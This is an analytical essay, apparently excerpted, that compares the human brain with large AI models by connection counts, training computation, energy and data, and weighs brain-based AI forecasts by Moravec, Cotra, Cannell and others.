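10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 and 6.4 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4.5. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. So training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as a person's brain has done by age 30, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much.

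Carlsmith's full range puts thirty years of brain activity at between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. Training GPT-4 took less than the upper figure, but training Grok 4 took five times that figure. The estimates for models are also uncertain. Epoch AI calculates that Grok 4's training took 246 million hours of processing on H100 chips, a common AI processor, but the calculation relies on statements from xAI that are often vague.

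Epoch AI calls training computation a useful proxy for what a model can do. But for many models, it infers the computation from test scores because the developers publish no details. For models whose training computation is known, these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They are reasonable guesses, but they aren't independent evidence that computation explains scores.

Counting only one lifetime may understate the compute brains need to produce exceptional skill. Go schools train tens of thousands of children for each world champion, and ten thousand lifetimes come to 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. By contrast, a developer who has trained one excellent Go program can copy it for almost nothing.

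Byrnes also notes that raising someone to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. He cites an estimate by the foundation executive Holden Karnofsky that the same ratio could be several hundred million for AI. Developers can afford such expensive training because its cost is spread across all the copies, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

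Energy comparisons also depend on what we measure. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, divides the brain's 20 watts by the speed of conversation and gets about 6 joules per word. Language models use less energy per word, but only when a chip handles many people's requests together. Moving the weights through the chip's memory takes a lot of energy, and handling requests together spreads that energy across them. The brain still achieves more synaptic operations per watt than most of the 170 AI processors in the review.

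| Measure | Brain | Model | Which has or uses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 150 trillion | 1.05 trillion (Mistral Large 4) | Brain, 140 times |
| Computation at the speed of speech | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 4.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s (Mistral Large 4) | Brain, 2,300 times |
| Computation for learning | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | Model, 500 times |
| Energy for learning | 5.6 megawatt-hours | 310,000 megawatt-hours (Grok 4) | Model, 56,000 times |
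| Words for learning | 435 million | 11 trillion (typical large model) | Model, 26,000 times |

Brains look bigger in the first two rows and smaller in the other three, so people can support either conclusion by choosing which rows to cite.

### The clock-speed argument

Harms compared weights with synapses during a dispute about speed. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that machines could think far faster than people. Transistors can switch billions of times per second, while even an unusually fast neuron spikes only about 100 times per second. If the work of one spike takes 1,000 transistor operations, a machine running a billion operations per second could do the work of a million spikes per second, one after another, making it 10,000 times faster than the neuron.

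Critics objected that 1,000 operations are far too few. Even a low estimate puts each neuron at 1,000 FLOP/s, and a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 20,000 transistors. Defenders replied that this counts the total work, most of which a machine can do in parallel, whereas speed depends on how many steps must happen in sequence. A processor takes about eight clock ticks to multiply two numbers, so it can do over 100 multiplications in a row in 1,000 ticks.

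Another critic argued that real AI chips aren't that fast. By this critic's calculation, an H100 takes a millisecond to update 7,000 neurons that all connect to one another, while the neurons take about ten milliseconds. But the critic allowed 700 billion operations, enough to multiply two 7,000-by-7,000 matrices. Updating the neurons only requires multiplying one such matrix by a list of 7,000 numbers, which takes about 100 million operations. The slowest part is reading the 49 million weights from memory. At 16 bits per weight and the 3.3 terabytes per second that Olin-Ammentorp gives for the H100, this takes 30 microseconds. The chip is therefore about 300 times faster than the neurons, which is still much less than 10,000 times.

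Memory also limits how fast language models can write. If one such chip could hold all of Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits per weight, it would have to read 49 gigabytes for each token. That would take about 15 milliseconds, so the chip could write at most 67 tokens per second, roughly 15 times the speed of speech. Spreading the model over more chips speeds up reading the weights, but the chips then have to exchange results at every layer.

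The commenter who thought that human brains "aren't too special algorithmically" at first rejected the book's argument, then accepted that it was roughly right about speed. But the argument has little to do with ability, because Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a machine can already do human-quality thinking and ask how fast it could go. Making a model 10,000 times faster wouldn't give it a way of learning that it lacks, although it would help with problems it can solve by thinking for longer.

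### Forecasts based on the brain

Moravec used his retina estimate to predict when computers would match people. In 1998, he multiplied the retina's 10⁹ calculations per second by about 100,000, the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, and got 10¹⁴. He expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s, and machines with humanlike abilities to follow soon after.

Moravec was right about the hardware. A high-end gaming graphics card from 2022 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. But no such computer can do everything a person can, and neither can any robot. Moravec thought that computing power set the pace of AI research and that software would keep up with it. The rapid progress that larger networks have brought since 2012 supports this view. However, the most capable models run in data centres and took far more computation to train than to run, and his forecast covered only the computation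 needed to run a mind.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train AI that changed the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main approach was to imagine a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, then estimate how many training examples it would need. The total depended on how long the network has to act before its performance can be judged. Her central estimates were about 10³⁰ FLOP if this takes seconds, 10³³ if it takes much longer, and 10³⁶ for the longest tasks. Her other estimates ranged from the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, adjusted upwards because machine learning is less efficient, to the computation of all evolution, around 10⁴¹ FLOP. She combined the estimates into a median date of about 2050 for such AI, which she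 moved to 2040 in 2022.

Grok 4's training used 1/2,000 of the 10³⁰ FLOP in the lowest of the three central estimates. Epoch AI finds that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, and at that rate it would take nearly five more years to reach 10³⁰. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that a network of American data centres could have enough power for training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030, which is still far below the two higher central estimates.

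Growth has also been less steady than the trend suggests. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, training a model with 100 times GPT-4's computation would take about 800,000 H100 chips running for months, but OpenAI had the equivalent of perhaps 500,000 in total and needed many of them to serve users and run experiments.

It's too early to call Cotra's forecast wrong, because AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But models with far less computation than any of her three central estimates already do much of the programming at some AI companies, which makes the highest estimate look excessive for that kind of work. Cannell objected that her method would have put primate-level vision well in the future, even though he thought networks had already achieved it. A defender replied that more optimistic inputs to the same model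 would give a date in the 2020s. So the date depends heavily on choices that we can't settle by measuring the brain.

In 2021, Yudkowsky objected to using brain comparisons to forecast AI, because brains and machines use resources differently. He pointed out that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He considered a FLOP count no better, since the computation a task requires depends on the algorithm, and nobody knew which algorithm AI researchers would use. Karnofsky defended Cotra's work as a way to put limits on the date of human-level AI rather than find it exactly.

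Later models partly support Yudkowsky's objection. Training GPT-4 took more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime, by Carlsmith's central estimate, but nothing special happened when models passed that amount. GPT-4 had more knowledge than any person and still failed at simple tasks, so it was neither above nor below human level overall. The objection does not count against the broader claim that more computation makes models more capable, which has held up well since 2021.

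Cannell proposed a simpler forecast in 2022. He ranked brains and artificial networks by ability and argued that the order mostly follows the total computation each used while learning. A honeybee's billion synapses, each operating 100 times a second for about a million seconds, perform 10¹⁷ operations. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and he estimated that a human brain uses 10²⁵ by age 30, ten times what Carlsmith's central estimate implies. Cannell gave a 75% chance of human-level general AI by 2032.

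His deadline is still six years away. GPT-4 passed his figure for a human lifetime by 2023, but this doesn't contradict him, because he expected many such models to lack the architecture and training needed for general intelligence. His theory is hard to test, partly for that reason and partly because it is hard to rank programs against animals. He first wrote that an AI trained on Minecraft videos played as well as expert humans, then withdrew the claim when an organiser of a Minecraft AI competition disputed it. He still placed the program somewhere between a cat and a raven, while the organiser thought it was well below a cat.

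### Progress and the ratio

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. In May, it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is at least 270 times longer. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Most of its tasks also involve software, so these estimates don't mean the newer model is 270 times more capable in general.

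The ratio of synapses to weights can't have changed by a factor of 270. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion weights, as is commonly rumoured, a model with 270 times as many would have nearly 490 trillion, over three times the number of synapses in the neocortex. At 8 bits per weight, just storing one copy would take about 6,000 H100s. Mythos Preview is almost certainly much smaller. A modest increase in size could still explain much of its time horizon, since a small improvement in each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing a long task. If a model has to get 100 steps right, raising its success rate per step from 98% to 99.3% raises its chance of finishing from 13% to 50%.

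Because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish model sizes, we can't tell how much of the progress came from more weights and how much from better training or longer reasoning. For example, one outside guess is that GPT-4.5 has about 8 trillion weights, which would make its ratio of synapses to weights 19. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 performed better a few months later. OpenAI charged much less for GPT-4.1, which suggests it was smaller, but a low price can also reflect more efficient chips or a smaller profit. Without the sizes, outsiders can't plot ability against the number of weights for the best models to see whether the remaining factor of 100, or 15, matters.

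### What the ratio is evidence for

If the brain does something better than a transformer, either its size or its algorithm could explain this. The larger the brain is relative to the transformer, the less we need a better algorithm to explain the result.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose we start with even odds that the brain has a better algorithm. With equal numbers of connections, a brain with a better algorithm would beat a transformer at some task 90% of the time, and one with an equally good algorithm would win 30% of the time. Learning that the brain wins raises the probability of a better algorithm to

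0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

Now give the brain 100 times more connections, and suppose this lets it win 80% of the time even with an equally good algorithm. The same victory then raises the probability only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

The ratio has removed most of the evidence for a better algorithm.

This argument applies only to advantages that size can produce. If brains follow the usual scaling laws, their size explains little of why people need so much less text than models. The case for a better algorithm therefore rests on how little data people need, and it would be about as strong if the ratio of synapses to weights were 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1.

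Brains have more connections than transformers, which could help explain their advantages. But a brain uses 500 times less training computation than Grok 4, which makes those advantages harder to explain by resources and a better algorithm more likely. Better experience or inborn knowledge could still be the reason.

Harms attributes the brain's advantages over AI models both to its size and to its doing "fancier things". If the brain is ahead because it is bigger, models should catch up on many tasks as developers add weights. If it also does fancier things, a transformer with 100 trillion weights should still fall short at some of them, even with good training. The 100-to-1 ratio supports the size explanation, but it weakens the case for the other one because size could explain the same advantages.

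Hinton's original argument depends on the ratio of synapses to weights. The argument implies that a brain-sized network trained by backpropagation could hold far more knowledge than any person, and that brains would hold more if they used backpropagation on the same experience. With 100 times as many synapses as weights, the difference in knowledge per connection is 100 times larger than the difference in total knowledge. The ratio therefore supports his claim about storage, but it can't show why the difference exists.

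Byrnes expects the number of synapses to be a poor guide to how large an AI must be. He predicts that researchers who understand the brain's algorithm could run it on a single gaming computer with a small fraction of the brain's connections. The 100-to-1 ratio is not evidence for or against this prediction, because he would expect brains to have many synapses whether or not an AI needed that many weights. Models that succeed with a hundredth of the brain's connections are evidence for his view, but so far only for the tasks they do well. It would be evidence against his view if every further gain in ability required models to approach 100 trillion weights.

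Gwern's catapulting hypothesis predicts that an enormous network could learn to generalise like a person from as much data as a person gets, but a smaller network trained the same way could not. The hypothesis fits the brain's large number of synapses better than the ordinary scaling law does, but this is weak evidence for it because he proposed it partly to explain that number. The more relevant ratio for him is synapses per token of language, which developers could match with far fewer than 100 trillion weights by training on much less text.

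### An existence proof and an upper bound

Even with these problems, brain estimates show that some amounts of computation can be enough to do what a brain does. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. We can work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel. If the answer is 100,000, that many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

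The human brain is proof that a physical system can do science and learn a language on about 20 watts. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a computer could do these things with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The estimate assumes that signals passing through synapses account for most of the relevant computation. The requirement could be higher if a process that neuroscientists have overlooked performs much of that computation.

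The bound also assumes enough memory. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the number of synapses in the whole brain by the 4.7 bits per synapse that Bartol and colleagues measured, and gets between 59 and 590 terabytes. The largest AI processor in the review stores 288 gigabytes. That is enough for a person's learned information if Byrnes is right that it fits in 100 gigabytes, but a computer that has to reproduce all the synapses would need hundreds or thousands of these processors.

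The corresponding upper bound for learning is 10²⁴ FLOP. It applies to a machine that learns as a brain does, with the brain's inborn inclinations and a person's experience. Nobody knows how to build such a machine. A transformer learns differently, so it could need much more than 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the same abilities. The bound also excludes the search for the right algorithm, which might take thousands of failed training runs or a new idea.

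Brain comparisons don't give a lower bound on the computing power needed for human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could probably write a program with human-level general intelligence for a 286, a computer chip from 1982, and that people might eventually write one for a home computer from 1995. Byrnes doubts the first claim because a 286 can use at most 16 megabytes of memory, which he thinks is too little to hold what a person needs to know about the world.
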